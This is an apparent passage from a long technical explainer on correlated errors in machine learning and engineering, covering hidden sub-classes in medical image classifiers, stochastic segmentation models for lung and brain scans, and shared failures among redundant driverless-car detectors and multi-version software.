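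Kirichenko and colleagues removed both unusual combinations of bird and background from the Waterbirds training data. Worst-group accuracy dropped to 38.4%, but it was still 94% with plain grey backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds without seeing either unusual combination, so a network can learn the features it needs for a group that is missing from its training data. Correcting the last layer would still require some examples of the missing combinations.

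People can sometimes make test images by adding a suspected cue to a picture. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* describes blending patches from benign images into photographs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, to measure how the network's prediction changes. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tests a cue that may instead push predictions toward "malignant", since dermatologists' ink marks may be more common on worrying lesions. The researchers added four purple dots to synthetic pictures of light and dark skin and measured the change in the model's predicted probability of "malignant".

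Liu, Liu and colleagues instead use a category broader than the labels, such as "bird" for Waterbirds. A pretrained vision-language model shows which parts of an image belong to that category, and training steers the classifier towards those parts. This method suits images with a coloured patch, because the patch lies outside the lesion. It is less likely to help with a rare type of lesion, where the difference is in the lesion itself.

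Even a group with training images can contain hidden sub-classes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within a minority group of Waterbirds between training and testing. Most methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. After a similar change to CelebA, one method that had been slightly ahead on the original data fell by about 34.7%. The paper's own method, which allows for changes within groups as well as between them, held up much better. The original labels would not have revealed the problem, because every image was still in the correct group.

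## Lung and brain scans: modelling pixel errors that occur together

The networks for chest X-rays and skin lesions gave one answer per image. Other networks label every pixel, for example to outline a lung nodule (a small spot that may be cancer) on a CT scan. When these networks make mistakes, they often add or miss a whole region. One response is to adjust the finished labels so that neighbouring pixels agree. Another is to have the network produce several possible label maps, so that a doubtful region appears whole in some and is absent from others.

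### Smoothing with a random field

A *random field* gives a probability to each complete map of labels. Programs usually work with its *energy*, which is low for probable maps. A simple version is:

```
E(y)  =  Σi −log P(yi | image)  +  β × (number of joins whose pixels have different labels)
```

The first term is low when each label *yi* matches the network's probability for that pixel. The second adds a penalty β for each pair of adjacent pixels with different labels. The program then searches for the map with the lowest energy.

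*Multiscale Conditional Random Fields for Image Labeling*, by He, Zemel and Carreira-Perpiñán, contrasts Markov random fields with conditional random fields. A *Markov random field*, as usually applied to images, models the measurements and the labels together. It keeps the calculation manageable by making strict independence assumptions, such as the class-conditional independence that Poole criticised. A *conditional random field* models only the labels given the image, so it needs no such assumption about the measurements. The formula above is a conditional random field, but its first term still adds up the network's probabilities as if each pixel were a separate piece of evidence.

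Suppose a network gives "nodule" a probability of 80% throughout a square patch of healthy lung, and gives the right label 80% everywhere else. Correcting one pixel raises the first term by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. With β = 1, correcting the whole patch has these effects:

| Wrong patch | Rise in first term | Fall in second term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 1.4 | 4 | Removed |
| 2 × 2 | 5.5 | 8 | Removed |
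| 3 × 3 | 12.5 | 12 | Kept |
| 4 × 4 | 22.2 | 16 | Kept |

A patch's area grows faster than its perimeter, so the field always keeps patches above a certain size. The nine pixels of the third patch count as nine separate pieces of evidence for a nodule, even if a single scar caused the network's error at all of them.

The field can also enlarge a clump of errors. A correctly labelled pixel in a notch at the edge of the patch might have three mislabelled neighbours and one correct one. Switching it to the wrong label raises the first term by 1.39 and lowers the second by 2, so the field mislabels that pixel too.

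He and colleagues gave their pixel classifier an adjustable weight because the classifier could be confidently wrong. Here, halving the weight of the first term would remove false patches up to five pixels wide, but it would also remove real nodules of the same size that were detected with the same confidence.

Krähenbühl and Koltun (2012), in *Efficient Inference in Fully Connected CRFs with Gaussian Edge Potentials*, made it practical for a conditional random field (CRF) to link every pair of pixels instead of only neighbours. *Efficient Multi-Scale 3D CNN with Fully Connected CRF* (2016) applies their method to brain scans to remove small isolated regions and holes. The links depend on brightness as well as position, which helps an outline follow visible edges. But if a hidden sub-class has a uniform, distinct brightness, the CRF will link its pixels most strongly to each other, and may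 spread an error across the sub-class instead of removing it.

According to the review *Embracing Imperfect Datasets* (2019), the method brought marginal gains on brain tumours and needed extensive manual tuning. In *A deep learning model integrating FCNNs and CRFs for brain tumor segmentation* (2017), a random field made outlines more consistent, and a separate clean-up step reduced false positives.

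Simple clean-up rules are still common. Sadique et al. (2026), in *CarveMix-RC*, describe filters based on size and shape as an important part of modern pipelines. In *Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* (2026), deleting every predicted lesion smaller than five voxels (three-dimensional pixels) raised a score that combines missed and false lesions from 0.757 to 0.842, but lowered the share of small lesions found from 87.3% to 85.5%. This trade-off is worthwhile when the false regions are tiny. A rule that keeps only the largest regions fails when a false region is bigger than the structure the network should find, as *Deep convolutional neural networks for brain image analysis on magnetic resonance imaging* (2017) points out.

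### Drawing several whole maps

A smoothed map is still a single prediction. A network can represent uncertainty by giving each pixel a probability, but those probabilities don't show which pixels would be wrong together.

*Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (Monteiro, Pawlowski and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a line of 21 pixels that has two equally likely label maps. The first seven pixels are always on and the last seven always off. The middle seven are all on in one map and all off in the other. A model that draws each middle pixel independently makes all seven agree only 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1.6%, of the time, so almost every map it draws matches neither of the two.

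Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2018), in *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images*, solved this by giving all the pixels the same random numbers. To produce a map, their program does the following:

1. A U-Net, a standard network for labelling pixels, calculates a list of features for each pixel.
2. A second network looks at the image and outputs the mean and spread of six random numbers, together called *z*. The program draws one set of values.
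3. The program attaches those six values to the features of every pixel, and a small final network converts the result into a map.

Drawing *z* again gives another map. During training, a further network takes the image and an annotator's outline, and produces values of *z* meant to reproduce the outline. The training objective penalises differences between the outline and the resulting map, and between these values of *z* and those that the second network would draw from the image alone.

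The probability of a complete map is then:

```
p(y | image)  =  average over z of  ∏i p(yi | image, z)
```

This has the same form as Poole's corrected rule, which multiplies across pixels before averaging over the hidden variable. The hidden variable here is shared by the whole image and used to predict labels, whereas Poole's was a sub-class shared by one region and used to predict measurements.

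Monteiro and colleagues instead placed the shared randomness in the pixel *scores*, the numbers that a network converts into probabilities. Their Stochastic Segmentation Network (SSN) gives the scores a joint normal distribution with this covariance:

```
Σ  =  P Pᵀ  +  D
```

*P* has a row for every score and, in the main experiments, ten columns. Each column describes a pattern of changes that happen together across the image. *D* is a diagonal matrix that adds separate noise to each score. An image of 128 by 128 pixels with two classes has 32,768 scores, so a full covariance matrix would have more than a billion entries. *P* and *D* together contain only about 360,000 numbers, which the network can calculate in one pass.

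Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show the effect. For simplicity, give each pixel one score, and label it "nodule" if the score is above zero:

```
Score 1  =  3u + v1
Score 2  =  3u + v2
```

Here *u*, *v1* and *v2* are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each score has a variance of 10, and their covariance is 9, so their correlation is 0.9. When *u* is 1, both scores rise by 3, and the separate noise rarely brings either below zero. When *u* is −1, both fall by 3. The labels therefore usually flip together:

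| Labels | Independent scores | Shared factor |
|---|---|---|
| Both nodule | 25% | 43% |
| Both background | 25% | 43% |
| One of each | 50% | 14% |

Each pixel is "nodule" half the time in both columns, so checking calibration one pixel at a time can't distinguish the two models. A column of *P* can also push two pixels in opposite directions, which would, for instance, move an outline sideways.

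### Tests on lung nodules

Both teams used LIDC-IDRI, a collection of 1,018 chest CT scans. Four radiologists from a pool of twelve marked the nodules on each scan. Kohl and colleagues cut out small images centred on spots that at least one radiologist had outlined. The other radiologists could leave the image blank, and about 40% of the annotations in Monteiro and colleagues' data were blank.

To compare a set of maps with a set of outlines, the teams used the *generalised energy distance*:

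```
D²  =  2 × average d(map, outline)  −  average d(map, map′)  −  average d(outline, outline′)
```

The distance *d* is 0 for two identical shapes and 1 for two that don't overlap. If half of the radiologists outline the same nodule and half leave the image blank, a network that always draws the nodule scores 0.5, and one that draws it half the time scores a perfect 0. A network that labels each pixel of the nodule at random scores about 0.33. This is better than the score for always drawing the nodule, even though no radiologist would produce such a speckled map, so a good score doesn't guarantee realistic maps.

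Monteiro and colleagues compared five models, each trained on all four sets of annotations. PHiSeg, a successor to the Probabilistic U-Net, has random variables at several levels of detail. *Diversity* is the average distance between two maps from the same model.

| Model | D² (lower is better) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary U-Net | 0.607 | 0 |
| Independent noise at each pixel | 0.622 | 0.007 |
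| Probabilistic U-Net | 0.252 | 0.469 |
| PHiSeg | 0.224 | 0.496 |
| SSN | 0.225 | 0.609 |

The model with independent noise learned to barely use that noise, probably because one probability per pixel can already express everything it adds. The three joint models did far better. But the SSN's maps varied considerably more than the radiologists' outlines, which had a diversity of 0.399.

The SSN also had the best Dice score, which measures overlap from 0 to 100%. The SSN scored 68.5% where a radiologist had outlined something, and the Probabilistic U-Net scored 50.6%. This comparison is less clear because the SSN's prediction came from its average scores, while the other models' predictions came from averaging many sampled maps.

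In Kohl and colleagues' experiments, the Probabilistic U-Net beat ensembles of separately trained networks when each method produced four or more maps. It was only slightly better at recognising images on which radiologists disagreed about whether there was a nodule (73.6% correct, compared with 69.9%).

### Tests on brain tumours

Monteiro and colleagues also used 285 MRI scans from BraTS 2017, a brain-tumour dataset in which one radiologist outlined each tumour. They added their method to DeepMedic, an existing network for brain scans. They left out the version with independent noise because it had again stopped varying.

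| Model | Dice, whole tumour | D² | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMedic | 88.2% | 0.886 | 0 |
| SSN, trained on smaller blocks | 88.0% | 0.635 | 0.312 |
| SSN, trained on larger blocks | 88.7% | 0.689 | 0.217 |

Each scan has only one outline, so the last term of D² is zero. The figures therefore imply an average distance from the radiologist's outline of 0.443 for DeepMedic and 0.474 for the maps from the first SSN. The sampled maps were slightly worse on average, and their better D² came entirely from the term that rewards diversity. That reward is fair if the maps vary where the true outline is in doubt, but we can't confirm this for any particular patient from one outline.

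The extra maps may still be useful to a radiologist who chooses among them. On average, 26% of them had a higher Dice score than the SSN's main prediction, but a program working alone could not identify which ones.

### Corrections from later work

Six numbers shared by a whole image can't easily describe many objects that vary separately. In *A Hierarchical Probabilistic U-Net for Modeling Multi-Scale Ambiguities* (2019), the original design scored 0.13 for overlap when outlining individual nerve cells, while a version with random variables at several scales scored 0.60.

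SSNs have a related limit. In *Flow Stochastic Segmentation Networks*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Todd and colleagues (2025) proved that adding columns to *P* brings diminishing returns in the variety of patterns the label maps can express. They also report that training is unstable, and that adding columns on real scans made an SSN's label maps stop varying. In a test with artificial images of squares, pluses and dots, an SSN with two columns produced shapes that were not in the data.

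Their replacement, Flow-SSN, starts with independent noise around a first guess for each pixel. A small second network turns that noise into a coherent map, usually in many steps. The method does not use a fixed number of patterns. On the lung images, it lowered D² to 0.181, compared with 0.212 for their own improved SSN and 0.252 for the Probabilistic U-Net.

A better D² may not make a model more useful to a doctor, though. Todd, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-to-Latent Flow for Volumetric Stochastic Segmentation*, tested these models on 55 CT scans used to plan radiotherapy. The SSN scored 0.167, almost the same as the original Flow-SSN's 0.165. But on a scan that ten experts had outlined, the SSN's outlines were nested like rings, while the experts' outlines crossed one another. Todd and colleagues judged the SSN's outlines unsuitable for planning treatment. This is only one example,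 but it shows a failure that the score didn't reflect. *Ambiguous Medical Image Segmentation Using Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge* (2025) also cites shortcomings of the energy distance and reports other measures with it.

A broader comparison favours a much simpler method. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, ranked 19 combinations of methods on three tasks: detecting unfamiliar images, predicting where annotators disagree, and calibration. The table shows some of the average ranks, where 1 is best:

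| Method | Lung nodules | Tumours behind the nose | Eye photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary networks | 4.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Five SSNs | 7.9 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| One SSN | 15.7 | 13.5 | 12.2 |
| One Probabilistic U-Net | 15.2 | 18.3 | 15.7 |

None of the three tasks tests whether an individual map is coherent. Disagreement and calibration are measured pixel by pixel, so, as in the two-pixel example, they can't reveal whether labels flip together. The single models were also at a disadvantage in detecting unfamiliar images, because the ranking relied on disagreement between networks and a single model has only one. Christensen and colleagues recommend the ordinary ensemble unless someone needs a model that generates maps.

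They also note that disagreement in the lung data is mostly about whether a nodule is present rather than its shape. A single shared variable can represent a yes-or-no question well, so good results on this data may not carry over to harder outlines.

### Annotator disagreement and classifier failure

A hidden sub-class can cause either of two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from an ambiguous image, and more training data won't remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a network's limited experience. The Probabilistic U-Net and SSNs model aleatoric uncertainty.

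Kohl and colleagues' second experiment shows how such a model learns which pixels change class together. They randomly renamed whole classes in the training labels of street scenes. For example, all the cars in an image became "car 2" with a probability of 6/17. Doing this for five classes gave 32 combinations, with probabilities from 0.5% to 10.9%. The Probabilistic U-Net reproduced these frequencies closely, even for the rare combinations. It switched all the cars in an image at once because they were always renamed together in the training labels.

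The same mechanism can represent a hidden sub-class that the network can't distinguish. Suppose 80% of patches with a certain appearance are nodules and 20% are scars. Annotators with access to other scans label every patch correctly, marking the scars as background. An ordinary network gives each pixel an 80% probability of being nodule, so its map is wrong across the whole of every scar. A joint model can learn to include the entire patch in 80% of its maps and leave it out of the other 20%.

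It needs only training scans that contain both kinds of patch, not a label for scars or disagreement between annotators. Monteiro and colleagues' results support this. When they trained on one outline per lung image instead of four, the SSN still had a D² of 0.365, compared with 0.734 for independent noise.

Treating the pixels as independent makes the estimated nodule area look too precise, as it does with regional biomass totals. The joint model avoids this and so represents uncertainty more accurately, but its single most likely map is still wrong on every scar.

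If the training scans contained no scars, every such patch would have the label "nodule". The joint model would then include scars as nodules in all its maps, and the agreement between maps would look like confidence. Rare sub-classes cause a milder version of the problem. If 1% of the patches were scars, a perfectly trained model would leave the patch out of 1% of its maps, and there would be an 85% chance that 16 sampled maps all included it. The model would still leave the patch out of only 1% of its maps at a clinic that saw many patients with scars, because it learned the proportions in its training data.

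An ensemble is a more direct way to try to detect inputs unlike the training data, because separately trained networks may disagree about them. Ensembles were the best at detecting unfamiliar images in Christensen and colleagues' tests, but those images came from different cameras or had added blur, noise and similar changes, which affect the whole picture. A scar changes only a small part of an otherwise normal scan. Even on the unfamiliar images, the uncertainty from disagreement between networks was less than a fifth of the uncertainty attributed to ambiguity. Five networks trained on the same scar-free scans could all mistake a scar for a nodule.

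## Driverless cars: when redundant detectors miss the same objects

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was in the center turn lane, and part of the pickup stuck out into the traffic lane beside it. A driverless Waymo car came up behind the pickup in that lane and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

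Engineers often guard against failures with *redundancy*, giving the same job to more than one component. A driverless car may carry cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses), so that one can detect what another misses. Redundancy helps much less if all the sensors have trouble with the same objects.

### What went wrong in Phoenix

In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo explained that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that the error could occur when the wheels on a towed vehicle's rearmost axle were turned, so that the vehicle stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind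 the tow truck. Waymo marked the form's space for the cause of the defect "not reported". Waymo began installing new software nine days after the collisions and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024.

Waymo attributes the fault to a later step, which estimates where an object will go next. It does not say in either account that its cars failed to detect the pickup or misclassified it. Treating the case as a hidden sub-class is therefore an interpretation. On this reading, the broad class is "towed vehicle", and the software predicted well for vehicles that follow the tow truck but badly for those that don't. Checking this would require the error rates for both kinds, which neither document includes.

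Waymo described such encounters as exceptionally rare, but two of its cars had one within minutes of each other. Both cars met the same pickup on the same road, so the two errors were close together in both place and time. The second car was just as likely to make the error as the first because both ran software with the same defect.

### Other scenes that a fleet handled badly

Later recall reports also describe particular kinds of scene. The closest match to a hidden sub-class is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo reported that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones, either because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or because they failed to recognise the zone. Only the second would be a failure of perception.

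In two other cases, the cars apparently recognised the scene but responded wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car might detect water in a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down but not stop. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

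A 2024 recall of 672 vehicles is harder to classify. According to *Ads software error may cause crash* (2024), a summary of the recall, the cars could fail to avoid "a pole or similar object". This might mean that they did not detect the pole, or that they detected it but responded wrongly.

These recalls show that one fault can affect a whole fleet in one kind of scene, but not how often a camera and a lidar on the same car miss the same object.

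### Why separately built systems fail together

Software engineers studied shared failures long before driverless cars. One way to make critical software more reliable is to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and take a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, the vote is far more reliable than any one of them.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why this expectation is usually wrong. They imagined the whole population of programs that people might write for a task. For each input *x*, they defined a function θ(*x*), the share of those programs that would fail on it. Later researchers called this the *difficulty function*. If two teams work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on a particular input is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs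 gives:

```
P(both fail)  =  average of θ(x)²  =  (average of θ)²  +  Var( θ )
```

The first term on the right is the value expected if errors were independent. The second term has the same form as the covariance derived earlier from Poole's forest model, with the difficulty of an input replacing the error rate in a sub-class. It is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, where the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence would give two tails 25% of the time. The actual figure is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6², or 26%. Neither coin affects the other, but a tail on one makes the second condition more likely, and therefore a tail on the other.

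The effect is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated. Eckhardt and Lee calculated failure rates for an invented population of programs that failed on 0.02% of inputs on average, with no input causing more than 10% of the programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but because some inputs were harder than others, it would take seventeen.

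### Two detectors with one weak sub-class

The same arithmetic applies to two particular detectors, as long as nothing links their failures except the kind of scene. Suppose each detector fails on 1% of scenes. A hidden sub-class makes up 1% of scenes, and each detector fails on half of those. The sub-class then accounts for 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5% of all scenes, which is half of each detector's failures. The other half is spread over the remaining 99% of scenes:

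```
Failure rate on other scenes  =  0.005 / 0.99                      =  0.505%

Both detectors fail           =  0.01 × 0.5²  +  0.99 × 0.00505²
                              =  0.25%  +  0.0025%                 =  0.2525%
```

If the two detectors' errors were independent, both would fail 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of the time. The true rate of joint failure is about 25 times higher, and 99% of joint failures fall in the hidden sub-class.

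The second detector is still worth having, because it catches about three quarters of the objects the first one misses. Each additional detector of the same kind only halves the failure rate in the sub-class, so it takes seven detectors to get below the 0.01% that independence predicts for two.

These figures assume that the car responds if any detector reports an object. That rule also makes it respond to every detector's false alarms. A majority vote among three detectors reduces false alarms but does little to reduce misses in the hidden sub-class. If each detector misses an object half the time, a majority of the three also misses it half the time. The overall failure rate is then about 0.51%, compared with 0.03% if the detectors' misses were independent.

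### Choosing a different partner

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams drew from one population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that people deliberately build by different methods. Each method, A or B, has its own difficulty function:

```
P(both fail)  =  (average of θA) × (average of θB)  +  Cov( θA, θB )
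```

The covariance can be negative, so two detectors can miss the same object less often than they would if their errors were independent. This happens when one detector does well on the objects the other tends to miss. The table shows the results of pairing the first detector from the example with different partners.

| Second detector | Its own failure rate | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weak on the same sub-class | 1% | 0.25% |
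| Equally reliable on all scenes | 1% | 0.01% |
| Weak on a different 1% of scenes | 1% | 0.0076% |
| Less reliable, but equally so on all scenes | 3% | 0.03% |
| Very unreliable on all scenes | 30% | 0.30% |

A detector that fails three times as often can be a much better partner if it misses different objects. The last row shows the limit of this benefit. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, warn that if the second version is unreliable enough, the pair can be worse than two versions built by the better method, however much the two versions' failures differ. They also doubt that anyone could justify assuming negatively correlated failures in a real application. With majority voting among three versions, using different methods doesn't always help, even when the versions are equally reliable.

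### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence is a 1980s experiment reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference version.

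The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Pairs of versions differed greatly. In the table below, each pair has one version from each university, and the expected number is the product of the two versions' failure rates times a million.

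| Versions | Failures of each | Expected to fail together | Failed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 and 25 | 2,297 and 97 | 0.2 | 94 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |

Version 20 failed on every input that version 8 failed on, although different people at different universities had written the two versions. The failures of versions 6 and 22 were much closer to independent, so an average for the whole experiment is a poor estimate for any particular pair.

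Some of the shared mistakes resemble hidden sub-classes. Part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of those two angles. Their programs handled most sets of points correctly but failed on a kind the programmers had not thought of as a separate case.

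The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment strongly enough that the researchers published a rebuttal, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs and didn't mean the method never works.

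The same data support redundancy. When the researchers calculated the reliability of every possible majority vote among three versions, the average failure rate was about a tenth of that for a single version. Littlewood and colleagues report that multi-version systems were more reliable on average than single versions in every controlled experiment they knew of. However, some of the three-version systems in Knight and Leveson's data were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

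### Neural networks and sensors

A driverless car can have redundant sensors, redundant neural networks or both. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) studied the correlation between the errors of separate networks. They concluded that developers can't assume that the networks' errors are independent, even when the networks use different sources of data. They called their results preliminary and cautioned that the findings do not apply directly to sensors as physically different as cameras, lidar and radar.

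Independence matters so much to developers because they would need far less testing. According to Littlewood and colleagues, it takes about 46,000 trials without a failure to show with 99% confidence that a system fails at most once in 10,000 trials. Showing that a single detector fails at most once in 100 takes only about 460. If two such detectors failed independently, a developer could test each on its own and multiply their failure rates.

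The shortcut requires evidence that the detectors fail independently. In the worked example, the pair would fail together about 25 times in 10,000 scenes, so testing would quickly show that they do not. Much weaker dependence would take far longer to detect and can still invalidate a claim of one failure in a billion. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must be that reliable.

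### Estimating misses without ground truth

To measure how often a sensor misses objects, researchers normally need *ground truth*, a separate record of what was there. Collecting it on long test drives is slow and expensive. *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) proposes using the sensors to check each other, so that ordinary cars with standard sensors could supply the data.

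A simplified version shows how this can work. Suppose two detectors without false alarms cover a million scenes, each with one object. Nobody knows how many objects there are, but the records show how many both detectors saw and how many only one saw. If their misses are independent, the number missed by both is:

```
Missed by both  =  (seen only by A) × (seen only by B) / (seen by both)
```

Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. In the worked example, each detector would see 7,475 objects that the other missed, and both would see 982,525. The formula would put the number of objects missed by both at 57, when the true number is 2,525. It would also put each detector's miss rate at 0.76% instead of 1%.

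The mistake would not show up in those three counts, because two independent detectors and slightly fewer objects would fit them perfectly. A third sensor allows some checks on dependence, but objects that all three miss still go unrecorded.

Berk and colleagues' method allows for dependence between sensors. In tests on synthetic data, it recovered the correct reliabilities when the statistical model of errors and dependencies was adequate. They say the main challenge is checking that model without ground truth. Hidden sub-classes make this harder because the dependence comes from an unrecorded property of the scene.

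Later studies used real data. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* tested the method, and Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, applied a similar approach to a public Waymo dataset. They converted the lists of detected objects into a record of whether each place around the car was occupied. Some of their estimates were close to the true reliabilities, but the results changed with the settings they chose, and someone without ground truth would not know which settings to trust.

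Dependence between sensors' errors also determines how much test driving is necessary. Berk and colleagues (2017) modelled a car that uses a majority vote among its sensors, and found that test drives could feasibly show it to be reliable if the sensors' errors were only weakly dependent. They did not claim that real sensors meet this condition. An overview by Berk and colleagues (2018) still listed the dependence between perception errors as a subject for future work.

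### Different sensing physics

Sensors that work on different physical principles have different weaknesses. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of faults in sensors that observe a car's surroundings, gives the example of direct sunlight, which can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring distance. For isolated conditions like this, it is reasonable to assume that the sensors fail independently. That assumption can be wrong when software delays or freezes the data before the car combines them, or when the car has the wrong position or angle recorded for a sensor. In the second case, every sensor may appear to work normally even though their measurements no longer line up.

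*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) criticises the usual practice of merging camera, radar and lidar data into one picture of the surroundings. It recommends two separate channels, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each able to drive the car safely on its own. Mud on a camera lens would then not affect the radar and lidar channel.

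Separate channels protect well against mud, but not necessarily against an unfamiliar object. Littlewood and colleagues point out that using different physical principles makes physical failures less correlated but gives no assurance about design faults in the processing. If neither channel's developers had considered a pickup towed at an angle, both channels could measure it accurately and still predict its motion wrongly. An extra sensor feeding the same prediction software would help even less.

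Counting sensors is therefore a poor way to judge redundancy. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends asking which capabilities and failure conditions the sensors together cover. It also notes that a car may have enough coverage overall but too little in one area around it. For example, three forward-facing sensors do not help detect a cyclist approaching from the side.

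### Different training data

Training two networks on separate datasets is similar to having two teams write the same program. If both datasets come from ordinary driving in the same cities, both will contain few construction zones or vehicles towed in unusual ways. Although the images differ, both networks will get little training on the same rare cases.

Deliberately making the detectors different should work better. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that developers who know of two classes of input should choose one method that is strongest on the first class and another that is strongest on the second. For a driverless car, this could mean collecting extra training scenes of the kinds on which the existing detector fails. Gottschalk and colleagues also list the option of training networks specifically to make their failures less correlated. However, Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge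 that developers seldom know each method's strengths and weaknesses in advance.

### Testing by type of object

Tests on separate types of object can supply some of that knowledge. *The missing link* (2021) describes a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It sets a separate limit on perception errors for each driving condition and, within each condition, covers sequences of errors as well as single frames. For example, a car that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle may miscalculate its speed and turn left in front of it.

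Single-frame error rates can hide long runs of misses. Suppose a camera misses an object in one frame out of 60. If the misses are independent, it will almost never miss ten frames in a row. But if one object in 60 belongs to a type that the camera misses in every frame, the single-frame rate is the same, while the chance of ten misses in a row is also one in 60. Checking more frames helps only if the misses depend on details that change between frames.

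The types also have to be narrow enough. Suppose testers of the two detectors in the worked example include the weak sub-class in a broader type covering 10% of scenes. Each detector fails on about 5.5% of the scenes of that type. If the testers square the failure rate for each type and average the results over all scenes, they estimate a joint failure rate of 0.032%. This is closer to the true rate than the 0.01% they would get by assuming full independence, but it is still only an eighth of the true rate. Slice discovery could suggest narrower types, and the testers should count joint failures directly wherever they can.

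Even a few examples of a narrow type can be informative. In 20 scenes from the weak sub-class, each detector would fail on about ten, and both would fail together on about five.

### Reports from the whole fleet

A fleet can encounter rare scenes that no test included. Because the cars run identical software, they share its faults, but one correction can reach them all. After Phoenix, Waymo updated every affected car in only about a month.

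Reports shared with a regulator could let other companies learn from the same scenes. Companies in the United States must already report certain crashes involving automated driving. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), a copy of one of these records for a Waymo car, gives the version of the driving system, the weather, the type of road and what the car was doing. Under "crash with", it lists only "Other, see Narrative". If unusual objects all go into "other", an analyst has to read the written descriptions to find a pattern.

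Crash reports are also a biased sample of perception errors. They leave out objects that a car failed to detect but did not hit. The record also carries a warning that involvement in a crash does not establish fault. To calculate an error rate for vehicles towed at an angle, an analyst would also need to know how many of them the fleet had passed safely.
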